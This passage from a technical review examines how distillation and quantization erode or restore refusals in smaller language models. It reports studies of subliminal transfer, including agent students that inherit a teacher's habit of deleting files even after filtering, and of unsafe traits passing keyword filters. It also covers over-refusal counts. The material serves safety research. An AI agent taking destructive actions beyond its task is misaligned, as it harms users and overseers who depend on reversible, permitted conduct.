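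Cha and Cho began with points in a plane that form eight clusters. They fitted a teacher made of four bell curves to the points, and the curves had weights of 15%, 26%, 24% and 33%. They then sharpened the teacher by raising each weight to a power $\beta$ and rescaling. At $\beta=4$ the smallest weight would fall from 15% to 2.5%. At $\beta=100$, the value they used, practically every sample comes from the curve with the largest weight. A student with a single bell curve had a precision of −20.26 and a recall of −2.64 when it trained on the original points. When it trained on the sharpened teacher's samples, precision rose to −0.70 and recall fell to −42.45.

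The same trade-off appeared in language models, though it was far milder. Cha and Cho treated SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion weights as the original and sampled 10 million texts from it. A teacher with 360 million weights learned from those texts and wrote 10 million of its own at each of four temperatures. (Lower temperatures favour the likeliest words, much as a higher $\beta$ does.) Students with 135 million weights then trained from scratch:

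| Student's training text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| From the original, without a teacher | −5.60 | −4.01 |
| From the teacher, temperature 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| From the teacher, temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| From the teacher, temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| From the teacher, temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |

All five students are the same size, so size alone can't explain the shrinking coverage. Adding a teacher at temperature 1.0 lowered recall by only 0.03. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 reduced it by another 0.30, or 90% of the total loss. Engineers could therefore recover most of the lost coverage by raising the sampling temperature back to 1.0. The study doesn't identify which texts the students neglected. Part of the rise in precision may come from repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

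### What top-k targets leave out

Storing only the teacher's $k$ most likely tokens at each position removes the tail before training starts. Anshumann and colleagues, whose students did worse with the top 12 tokens than with 12 random ones, trace the problem to the gradients. If $K$ is the set of stored tokens, the gradient on a stored token's score is

$$\Big(\sum_{j\in K}\pi_T(j)\Big)\,\pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v),$$

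and for any other token the last term is zero. Training settles where the gradient vanishes. Suppose the teacher gives five tokens 70%, 20%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and the engineer stores two. The student then learns 78%, 22% and three zeros. A larger student would only learn the wrong distribution more exactly.

Drawing tokens at random from the teacher's distribution avoids this bias. With ten draws, the 1% token is missing at about 90% of positions, and a single appearance gives it a weight of 10%, so its weight averages 1% over many positions. The targets are noisier at each position, but the expected gradient is the same as with the full distribution. In a student with 300 million parameters, the gradient from 12 randomly drawn tokens was within 4 degrees of the full gradient. The angle was 58 degrees with the top 12 tokens and 30 degrees with the top 300.

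Training on only the teacher's top tokens can also increase the probability a student gives to all the others. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, studied distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. A common shortcut rescales both models' probabilities to add up to one over the teacher's top tokens, so the objective does not depend on how much probability the student places elsewhere. In their runs, the probability outside the top tokens kept growing. As it rose from near zero to about 70% in one student, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from above 70% to below 20%. Adding one artificial token to represent everything outside the top 16 raised the final score on the MATH500 benchmark from 68.8% to 77.9%.

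With a single extra token, the student learns how much probability the tail has, but not which tokens are in it. Anshumann and colleagues tried the same idea with 50 stored tokens and got a loss of 2.77, better than plain truncation (2.80) but worse than the full distribution (2.75). Some of the tail therefore seems worth copying, but not all of it. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, list noise in the tail among the reasons distillation fails.

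### Rare tokens and rare behaviours

Top-k storage and low temperatures remove responses that are rare for a given prompt. Refusals, by contrast, are rare because few prompts are harmful requests. Given a harmful request, a well-trained teacher usually puts most of its probability on the ordinary words that open a refusal, so even top-1 storage would keep them.

Sharpening can even make some refusals more likely. If we treat refusing or answering as a single choice, a teacher that refuses a request 90% of the time will refuse it 94% of the time at temperature 0.8, and always if it picks the likeliest option. A teacher that refuses a borderline request 40% of the time will refuse it 38% of the time at temperature 0.8, and never if it picks the likeliest option. Sharpening therefore makes refusals more common on requests the teacher usually refuses and rarer or absent on those it usually answers,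 so the student's overall refusal rate can end up higher or lower than the teacher's.

If the transfer set contains no harmful requests, changing the temperature or the number of stored tokens doesn't help, because the teacher's refusals never appear in the data. Whether the student refuses such requests then depends on what it learned before distillation.

### Refusals that students already had

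In most refusal experiments, the student is a chat model that refuses harmful requests before distillation starts. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues tested in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (September 2026) whether those refusals survive training on harmless data. They distilled chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights into students from the same developers with 2 to 3 billion weights. The transfer set was Dolly, which has about 15,000 everyday instructions with reference answers. Half of the training loss came from those answers and half from forward KL to the teacher.

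They ran each distillation twice. One run used the model's chat format, in which special markers separate the user's words from the reply, and the other used plain text. Every test used the chat format. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each student answered on two benchmarks:

| Student | Benchmark | Before | After plain-text distillation | After chat-format distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
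| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

All three students became more compliant after chat-format distillation, while Qwen hardly changed after plain-text distillation. The chat format also improved performance on ordinary instructions more, so engineers have a reason to prefer it.

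Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but their test of mixed formats makes that less certain. Compliance rose by 1.2 to 2.3 points when only the student used the chat format, and changed by less than a point when only the teacher did. The large increases came when both used the chat format, and for Llama on HarmBench also when both used plain text. The combination of formats seems to matter, but it isn't clear why.

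Training can make a model comply with more harmful requests even when no teacher is involved. Training Qwen in the chat format on Dolly's reference answers alone raised its HarmBench compliance by 14.3 points, slightly more than distillation did. For Llama, the increase was 10.3 points without a teacher and 27.6 with one, so the teacher's probabilities seem to have added to the damage in that case.

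### Training on a teacher's refusals

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transfer set full of refusals would solve the problem. They used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher and trained three chat models on its replies to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages. They then tested the models on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge.

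The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the test prompts. After distillation, Gemma-2-2B's unsafe rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and averaged 19.7% over repeated runs. Qwen3-8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. Both increases were significant over repeated runs. Llama-3-8B's unsafe rate rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, which was not significant. Its share of safe replies fell significantly, but mostly because more replies were invalid, a category counted separately from unsafe replies.

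Zhang and colleagues had another model sort o1-mini's replies in the transfer set, and it classed only 57% as simple refusals. It classed another 33% as "boundary" cases. These included careful answers about controversial history, and multiple-choice questions about which of several replies is safe. A student that trains on thousands of long, helpful replies to dangerous-sounding prompts may learn to engage with such prompts without learning when the teacher would refuse. After the researchers removed the boundary cases, the smaller transfer set preserved refusals better than the full one, and two of the students gave fewer unsafe replies than before distillation.

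All three students also got worse at grade-school mathematics, by 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points, and removing the boundary cases didn't fix that. The transfer set was meant to teach safe replies, so the decline suggests that the training damaged earlier skills more generally.

### Missing examples, small students and overwritten training

A student can fail to refuse a request that its teacher refuses because the transfer set contained no examples of that refusal, because the student is too small to learn it, or because training overwrote what the student had already learned. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and the experiments can distinguish some of them.

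A lack of refusal examples can't by itself explain Budathoki and colleagues' results. Dolly's harmless instructions didn't teach refusal in either format, yet Qwen kept its refusals on HarmBench after plain-text training and lost many after chat-format training. Without such examples, nothing in the training opposes a drift towards answering, but something else has to cause the drift. Zhang and colleagues' experiment had plenty of refusal examples.

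Small size is an obstacle in other tasks. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (August 2026), Dang, Just and Jia trained students with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on two large models' solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they chose the solution to which the student already gave either the highest or the lowest probability. After five passes through the data, the 1.5-billion-weight student did better with likely solutions on nine of ten tests and tied on the other, while the 8-billion-weight student did better with unlikely solutions on nine of the ten. The smallest student often repeated the question or got stuck on a wrong answer.

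A shortage of storage doesn't explain this result. If each solution had 500 tokens and took 5 bits per token, the whole set would take 30 million bits. The student's 1.5 billion weights can hold about 3 billion bits, at the 2 bits per weight measured earlier. The small student more likely lacked the skills to use the solutions, or the width to represent them. The students' earlier training also differed, since they came from several generations of Qwen models, one of them specialised in mathematics.

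There is little evidence on whether larger students keep refusal better. Zhang and colleagues repeated their distillation with larger students, and unsafe replies still rose, by 8.4 points for Llama-2-13B, 6.8 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B. The Gemma and Qwen increases were smaller than in the 2- and 8-billion-weight students, which would be consistent with size helping. But the Llama increase was larger, and the bigger Gemma and Llama models are from different generations than the smaller ones.

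The best explanation for the lost refusals is that distillation overwrites the student's earlier training. Every student in these two studies could refuse before distillation, so its weights had room for refusal, and distillation didn't make the model smaller. How much a student loses then depends on how far the training text moves it from its earlier behaviour. This is supported by an experiment discussed below, in which copies of two chat models were each trained on the original model's replies to harmless prompts, and their compliance with harmful requests rose by only one or two points.

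None of this shows what would happen to a student that had never learned to refuse. To learn, it would need both examples of refusals and enough capacity, and it would have no existing refusal behaviour to overwrite.

### Traits that the training text doesn't show

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that doesn't refer to it, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a fondness for owls, had it write number sequences, and removed anything that referred to the trait. Students trained on the numbers still became fonder of owls. This is an exception to the pattern so far, in which a behaviour missing from the transfer set seemed to depend entirely on the student's earlier training.

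Refusal can change in the same way. In June 2026, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two chat models to different degrees, then had them answer only harmless prompts. Fresh copies of the unaltered models trained on these replies. A control copy trained on the unaltered model's replies to the same prompts. The transfer ratio compares the student's change with the teacher's:

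$$\tau=\frac{\text{student's compliance}-\text{control student's compliance}}{\text{altered teacher's compliance}-\text{original teacher's compliance}},$$

where compliance is the share of 100 harmful requests that a model answered.

| Model | Altered teacher's compliance | Student's compliance | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
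| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |
| Llama-2-7B | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The control students complied with 6% (Qwen) and 2% (Llama) of the requests, compared with 4% and 1% for the original models. Training on harmless data therefore had little effect, and nearly all of the change came from something in the altered teachers' replies. Llama's students changed little until their teacher had almost stopped refusing. The smaller differences are uncertain because the study used 100 requests and one student per setting. In addition, 19% of the most altered Llama teacher's outputs were garbled. The study also has no control for other disturbances of the teacher, so the transfer may not be specific to refusal.

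Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a similar effect in AI agents. Their teacher model tended to delete files or accounts when milder actions were available. It wrote plans for tasks that never call for deletion, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deleting anything. On 100 ambiguous tasks, students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training.

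Part of that increase had nothing to do with the teacher's habit. Students of a teacher that had learned reversible actions in the same format still chose destruction 6.9% of the time, and students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks did so 16.4% of the time. The teachers' plans were short and went straight to one action, which can teach a student to act before checking. When the researchers let students investigate first and actually carry out actions, this general effect nearly vanished. The habit didn't:

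| Student | Destructive action first | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Teacher with reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Teacher with the deletion habit | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Results varied widely between training runs. In the test on ambiguous tasks, the three runs gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

Refusal is a conditional behaviour, since a model has to refuse some requests and answer others, so it matters whether a student can inherit the condition as well as the behaviour. When Dang and colleagues gave a teacher a deletion habit that appeared only after a certain phrase, its students inherited none of it, perhaps because the teacher had learned it less firmly. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) reports partial success with a teacher that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The student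 was trained on number sequences, along with the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. It answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names.

The same study found that skills can also transfer. One teacher counted letters in phrases with 95.2% accuracy. A student trained on that teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at the counting task, while a student of the untrained model stayed at about 27%. A much harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, transferred in part when the student saw the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs, and the student's explained 38%. A student trained only on sampled words explained none of the variation, though it learned the right answer format. In all these experiments, the student scored below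 its teacher.

### Why shared weights matter

The transfer is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the student still learns only what the transfer set contains, including statistical traces that a reader or a keyword filter would miss. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work that traced most of the effect to a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Masking those tokens mostly removed the transfer. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, a simple classifier perfectly distinguished the biased teacher's filtered plans from the untrained model's. The filter may have contributed, because the teacher's habit affected which prompts survived it.

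Whether a student can use such traces depends on its own weights. Let the student start with weights $\theta$, and let the teacher be the same model after a small change $\Delta$. On a harmless input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

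$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ 0,$$

with $\eta$ the step size. The student can't move away from the teacher in this approximation, and it moves closer whenever the two outputs differ. Since the same weights also govern how the model treats harmful requests, its behaviour there can shift towards the teacher's too. The inequality doesn't guarantee that any particular behaviour will follow, and it says nothing about models with unrelated weights, where the same position in the network may do a completely different job.

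Experiments support much of this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But in October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small Pythia models and found that shared weights strengthen transfer without being strictly necessary. They counted the students that gained a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student had:

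| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| The order of the training data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

In OLMo models, sharing the starting weights mattered less than sharing the training text. Transfer can cross between models, perhaps partly because some of the signal is as simple as how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the teacher's sequences with random draws that had the same overall frequencies, Pythia students that shared the teacher's trained model still showed 40–92% of the original effect. In OLMo, only 5–36% remained.

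Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it comes from training small adapters instead of all the weights. In their experiments it was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions placed before each conversation. One student named wolves as its favourite animal in 50.4% of replies under the instructions used in training, but in 12.9% without any instructions, close to the original 8.9%. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-weight model, so adapters aren't essential. But the experiments on refusal, deletion and conditional habits all used adapters, whereas distillation for compression often trains every weight.

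A student that starts as a copy of its teacher may therefore pick up part of a behaviour even when the transfer set consists of unrelated text. Most small students don't start that way. When Tang and colleagues paired Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights, only 18% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 1.9 points. Dang and colleagues found more transfer between Llama models of different sizes: deletion rose from 3.6% to 16.6% in a 3-billion-weight student of an 8-billion-weight teacher, though one of the three runs showed none. A student made by pruning its teacher might inherit more because it keeps many of the teacher's weights, but none of these studies tested one.

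These experiments also mostly tested whether unwanted traits spread, and a teacher's caution may not transfer as readily. The closest test of that comes from Dang and colleagues, who trained a student from a teacher that favoured reversible actions. On tasks where deletion was the correct choice, the student took a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the untrained model. But the filter had left reversible actions in the student's training text, so the student may simply have copied them.

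## Experiments that restore refusals without adding bits

The distilled students that lost refusals had been able to refuse at the same size, which suggests that size wasn't the cause. A more direct test is to take a copy that has stopped refusing, keep its size fixed, and try to make it refuse again. Among all copies that fit in $b$ bits and reach a level $u$ on ordinary tasks, let

$$\ell_{\min}(b,u)=\min_{\text{size}\,\le\, b,\ \text{ability}\,\ge\, u}\ (\text{share of refusals lost}).$$

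A shortage of bits explains a copy's lost refusals only if $\ell_{\min}$ is about as large as the loss. The loss in any repaired copy of the same size and ability is an upper bound on $\ell_{\min}$. If a 4-bit copy has lost 40% of its refusals and a repaired one has lost 2%, at least 38 of the 40 points came from the objective, the data or the rounding method. A failed repair proves much less, because a better method might have succeeded.

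The test works only if we count all the bits. If a repair keeps a share $s$ of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, the copy uses an average of $4+12s$ bits per weight, so keeping 5% of the weights at 16 bits adds 0.6 bits per weight.

### Choosing a different rounding error

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, kept the size fixed and changed only the objective. They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits. Before rounding, their method multiplies each layer's weights by a matrix $T$ and its inputs by the inverse:

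$$WX=(WT)(T^{-1}X).$$

Without rounding, the two sides are equal, so the choice of $T$ only determines which rounding error the copy ends up with. The method merges $T$ into the stored weights, which takes no extra bits. Quantizers of this kind usually choose $T$ to minimise squared error or KL divergence. Wee and colleagues instead minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{chat}}\,\|\,p_{\text{copy}})-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{copy}}),$$

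where $p_{\text{chat}}$ comes from the chat model they are compressing and $p_{\text{base}}$ from the same model before its developers trained it to chat and refuse. This keeps the copy close to the chat model while moving it away from the base model. To keep the second term stable, they compute it only over the 500 tokens on which the two models differ most. The calibration text was 128 passages of WikiText-2, with no safety data, but the method does need the base model.

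For Llama-3.1-8B, they compared four objectives within the same quantizer:

| Copy | SafetyBench | MMLU (general knowledge) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 62.6% | 68.3% | 7.23 |
| Squared error, 4 bits | 57.2% | 62.2% | 8.37 |
| KL divergence, 4 bits | 58.0% | 62.3% | 8.28 |
| KL on the likeliest tokens, 4 bits | 57.5% | 62.8% | 8.29 |
| Contrastive loss, 4 bits | 60.1% | 62.7% | 8.41 |

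On SafetyBench, the contrastive copy regained 2.1 of the 4.6 points that the KL copy had lost, with the same number of bits and about the same general knowledge. But SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions on topics such as offensive language, health and privacy, and a model can pick the safe option yet fail to refuse a dangerous request. Wee and colleagues tested harmful requests only on Qwen2-7B, where the contrastive copy did best among the 4-bit copies.

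The size of the gain is also uncertain. SafetyBench scores were 58.1% with $\alpha=0.5$, 60.1% with 0.75 and 59.0% with 1. Wee and colleagues seem to have picked the best setting on the same benchmark, so the 2.1-point gain is probably somewhat overstated. The advantage over the best competing method was only 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 points for Qwen2-7B.

Subtracting a divergence is also risky. If the chat model gives a token less than $\alpha$ times the base model's probability, the loss can fall without limit as the copy's probability for that token approaches zero. When Wee and colleagues applied the loss to the whole vocabulary with $\alpha=1$, perplexity rose to 69,031, compared with 8.43 when they used the 500 selected tokens.

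The calibration text can matter as much as the objective. In *Frequency Matters*, Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) picked 128 passages one at a time, always taking the one with the most words not yet covered, so that rare words were well represented. They used these passages to compress Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits with GPTQ. On ANLI, a difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, the compressed copy scored 53.9%, compared with 46.5% when the passages were random and 58.4% for the original. Choosing better text therefore removed about 60% of the loss at the same bit width.

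The average gain over 11 tests was much smaller, at 0.9 points, and the study didn't test refusal. Calibrating on the subject of the test didn't always help either. With a quarter of the weights pruned, the copy calibrated on mathematics scored 76.3% on grade-school mathematics, while the one calibrated on general text scored 76.9%. Adding a few refusals to the calibration text may therefore not be enough to protect refusal. Training on the wrong examples can destroy it, as ten examples that encouraged compliance did in the AQLM copies.

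### Retraining in the same format

Q-resafe, the repair method that Chen and colleagues proposed after measuring that damage, trains the copy after quantization. For each prompt $x$, they collect a reply $y_o$ from the original and a reply $y_q$ from the quantized copy, and train the copy to prefer the original's. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_o\mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_o\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_q\mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_q\mid x)}\right),$$

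where $\pi_{Q_0}$ is the copy before the repair, $\pi_Q$ the copy during it, $\beta$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the copy becomes more likely to give the original's reply and less likely to give its own earlier one. Only the weights with the highest importance scores change, and the method rounds the changes to the copy's own low-precision format.

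The main test used harmless conversations as prompts. The table shows how a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat responded as training changed more of its weights. The original model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests and scored 6.65 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation.

| Share of weights that could change | Harmful requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 |
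| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 |
| 60% (default) | 1.8% | 7.1 |
| All | 1.6% | 7.3 |

The repair restored nearly all refusals of these requests, and general ability also rose. But the default setting changes most of the model, so the repair is not small. The copy also scored higher than the original on conversation, which suggests that the training improved it in ways unrelated to undoing the rounding.

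Chen and colleagues also compared two training objectives on their repair data. A 4-bit LLM-QAT copy still complied with 12.4% of harmful requests after ordinary training, but only 1.5% after preference training, which also lowers the probability of the copy's own earlier replies. For QLoRA copies, the figures were 26.9% and 2.4%. The bit width was the same in each pair, so the difference came from the training objective.

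It is less clear whether the repaired and unrepaired copies were the same size. Chen and colleagues list 3.5 gigabytes for both the repaired 4-bit Llama copy and the LLM-QAT copy, but 2.8 for the AQLM and QLoRA copies, a fifth less. The comparison with LLM-QAT therefore holds size fixed, and in that comparison compliance fell from 16.9% before repair to about 1.7% after. These sizes can only be approximate, because the paper lists the same ones for Gemma-7B, whose original is a third larger than Llama's.

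A second, training-free version of Q-resafe, which the study compares with AWQ, fails the equal-size test because it keeps the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits and rounds only the rest to 4. Under six ways of sampling replies, its compliance stayed within 1.3 points of the original model's, while AWQ's exceeded the original's by 4.5 to 17.3 points. If the protected share was the default 60%, this copy averaged 11.2 bits per weight, nearly three times as many as AWQ.

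### Half the bits and more refusals

In the next experiment, the smaller model refuses more than the larger one. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, start with a chat model that has lost refusals through further training, and restore them while quantizing it. They first train a simple classifier on each layer of the original, safe model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's internal activity. The quantizer then minimises a different loss for each kind of calibration prompt:

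$$\begin{cases}\|Wh-\widehat W\hat h\|^2 & \text{if the prompt is harmless,}\\[4pt]\lambda\log\!\big(1+e^{-(w^{\top}\hat h+c)}\big) & \text{if it is harmful.}\end{cases}$$

Here $h$ and $\hat h$ are a layer's activity before and after quantization, $w$ and $c$ come from the classifier, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On harmless prompts the copy should match the model it came from, and on harmful ones its activity should move deeper into the region the classifier labels harmful. This is a form of harm-weighted distortion, but it doesn't aim to reproduce the damaged model's behaviour on harmful prompts. Calibration used 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones.

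Tan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a mix of 90% everyday instructions and 10% harmful examples. At full precision, the model gave harmful replies to 44.2% of harmful requests. Quantizing it to 8 bits with Q-realign lowered that rate to 8.7%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.3% to 47.8%. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the rate was 13.6% and accuracy was 45.4%. For Gemma-2-9B, going from 16 to 8 bits lowered the rate of harmful replies from 67.1% to 4.0% and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

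The scales and clipping limits that the quantizer learns add almost nothing to the file size, so the 8-bit copies were about half the size of the models that had failed. The clipping limits probably account for most of the restored refusals, because ordinary 8-bit rounding changes refusal very little, while clipping can cut off large weights and change a model far more.

This experiment shows that a model of 7 to 9 billion weights can store refusal behaviour at 8 bits per weight, and much of it at 4 bits. Training, not compression, had removed the refusals.

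When Tan and colleagues tested their repair with both weights and activations at 4 bits, the harmful rate fell to 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They call the low harmful rate meaningless in this case, because a model that can't write a coherent reply can't write a harmful one either. The same thing happened when they calibrated only on harmful prompts.

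### Training on fifty tokens

A repair may need very little new information if the model can already refuse. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, test this on uncompressed chat models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Their teacher is the same model with its refusal direction added at one layer, which makes it refuse practically everything, including at least 95% of harmless instructions. A student that copied this teacher in full would be useless. They therefore look for the 50 tokens whose probability the added direction raises most consistently, and train the student only on those. The student writes its own replies to 100 harmful prompts, and training minimises

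$$\sum_{v\in V_{50}}\pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

at each position, where $V_{50}$ is the set of selected tokens. This is reverse KL restricted to 50 tokens out of a vocabulary of more than a hundred thousand. The whole procedure uses 420 instructions, including those needed to find the refusal direction.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | General ability | Harmless requests refused |
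|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 | 2.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 | 1.4% → 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 | 1.6% → 1.2% |

The harmful column averages seven benchmarks and the ability column five. The Qwen models improved most, while Llama-3-8B barely changed.

The results depend heavily on which tokens the training covers. When Li and colleagues selected the 50 tokens from Llama-3-8B's normal replies instead of the teacher's refusals, most were line breaks. Training on those tokens raised the model's compliance on one benchmark from 1% to 75%, with the same number of weights. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B on the whole vocabulary, it averaged 41.1% on mathematics and programming, compared with 44.9% for the restricted version.

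SafeSteer has not been tested on a compressed copy, so it is only indirect evidence about the bit limit. But the method needs a working refusal direction to build its teacher, and Chhabra and Khalili found one even in compressed models that had become much less safe. A hundred prompts or fewer might therefore be enough to make such copies refuse again.

### Has the original boundary returned?

A copy that has regained a general tendency to refuse may still not refuse the same requests as the original. It may have relearned a refusal phrase and a simple rule but not the exceptions, which probably take far more bits to describe. Such a copy would do well on the requests in these studies, most of which are plainly harmful.

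Tests of over-refusal usually use harmless prompts that sound harmful, as Prosvirnin and colleagues explain. The papers on Q-resafe, Q-realign and the contrastive loss report no such test. Their scores for general ability would reveal a copy that refused everything, but not one that refused to explain how to kill a Python process. Li and colleagues counted refusals of 805 ordinary, harmless instructions, such as "Who is Larry Page?", and the count roughly doubled in both Qwen models, from 18 to 32 and from 11 to 22. The increase may be larger on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Their count is rough because it treats any reply containing words such as "illegal" as a refusal.

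The repairs carried over to new harmful prompts. Tan and colleagues calibrated on one collection of harmful prompts and tested on another, and Li and colleagues tested on six benchmarks besides the one that supplied their training prompts. But some of the restored refusals may be weak. On SORRY-Bench, the repaired Qwen2.5-7B complied with 7.3% of requests when it always chose the most likely token and 12.3% when it sampled at temperature 1. The original model's rate barely changed with temperature (19.3% and 18.0%), so for many of the requests the repaired model refuses, it seems to be only slightly more likely to refuse than to comply.

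A repaired copy may also refuse by a different internal process. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, taught refusal to three models with three training methods and found that the method changed how the models compute refusals as well as how often they refuse. No method produced refusals that were at once spread over many components, harmless to general ability, and correctable with small edits. Two copies with equal refusal rates may therefore fail on different requests, or lose their refusals under different kinds of further training.

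A fuller check isn't hard to assemble. In their study of the attention cache, Xu and colleagues located the damage with 63 prompts of their own and measured it on 520 separate harmful requests, 450 over-refusal prompts and an instruction-following test.

### Two bits and below

The Q-resafe results suggest that most of the loss of refusals at 4 bits is avoidable. The repaired copy complied with 1.8% of plainly harmful requests and the original with 0.3%, so the bit limit can account for an increase of at most 1.5 percentage points in that test, compared with increases of 16 to 42 points in the unrepaired copies. This bound applies to one 7-billion-weight model and doesn't cover borderline requests.

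The bound is looser at lower precision. Repaired copies complied with 5.9% of harmful requests at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2, while the best unrepaired copies complied with 25.4% and 36.9%. At 2 bits, the repair removed about two thirds of the increase in compliance. The remaining 12 points may mark the start of a real bit limit, or the same training may be unable to correct the much larger rounding errors. Chen and colleagues give no scores for general ability at 2 or 3 bits, so some of the remaining refusals could come from a model that no longer works properly.

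Other evidence at 2 bits is mixed. Separate scales prevented nearly all of the refusal loss when Gemma-2-9B's attention cache was stored at 2 bits, but results for a cache may not apply to a model's weights. Kaya cites an audit that forced models in llama.cpp files to begin their replies compliantly and found that the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Small models have fewer bits in total, but they also tend to have narrower margins, so either could explain this pattern.

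None of these repairs has been tested below 2 bits. It may also be hard to isolate refusal there, because even the WaterSIC quantizer badly damaged a small Llama model at 1 bit, and a copy with that much damage would lose refusals along with almost everything else. The most useful range to test is probably between 1.5 and 3 bits, where copies can still do ordinary tasks. If several repairs left the same refusals missing, and only a larger file brought them back, the bit limit would be the most likely cause.

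## Copies in use, and how a rare loss could be detected

Researchers made most of the copies discussed so far for study, so they knew what the originals could do. The transfer sets and later training of copies used outside research are often secret. The largest reported cases come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject because its own models were copied.

### Sixteen million exchanges

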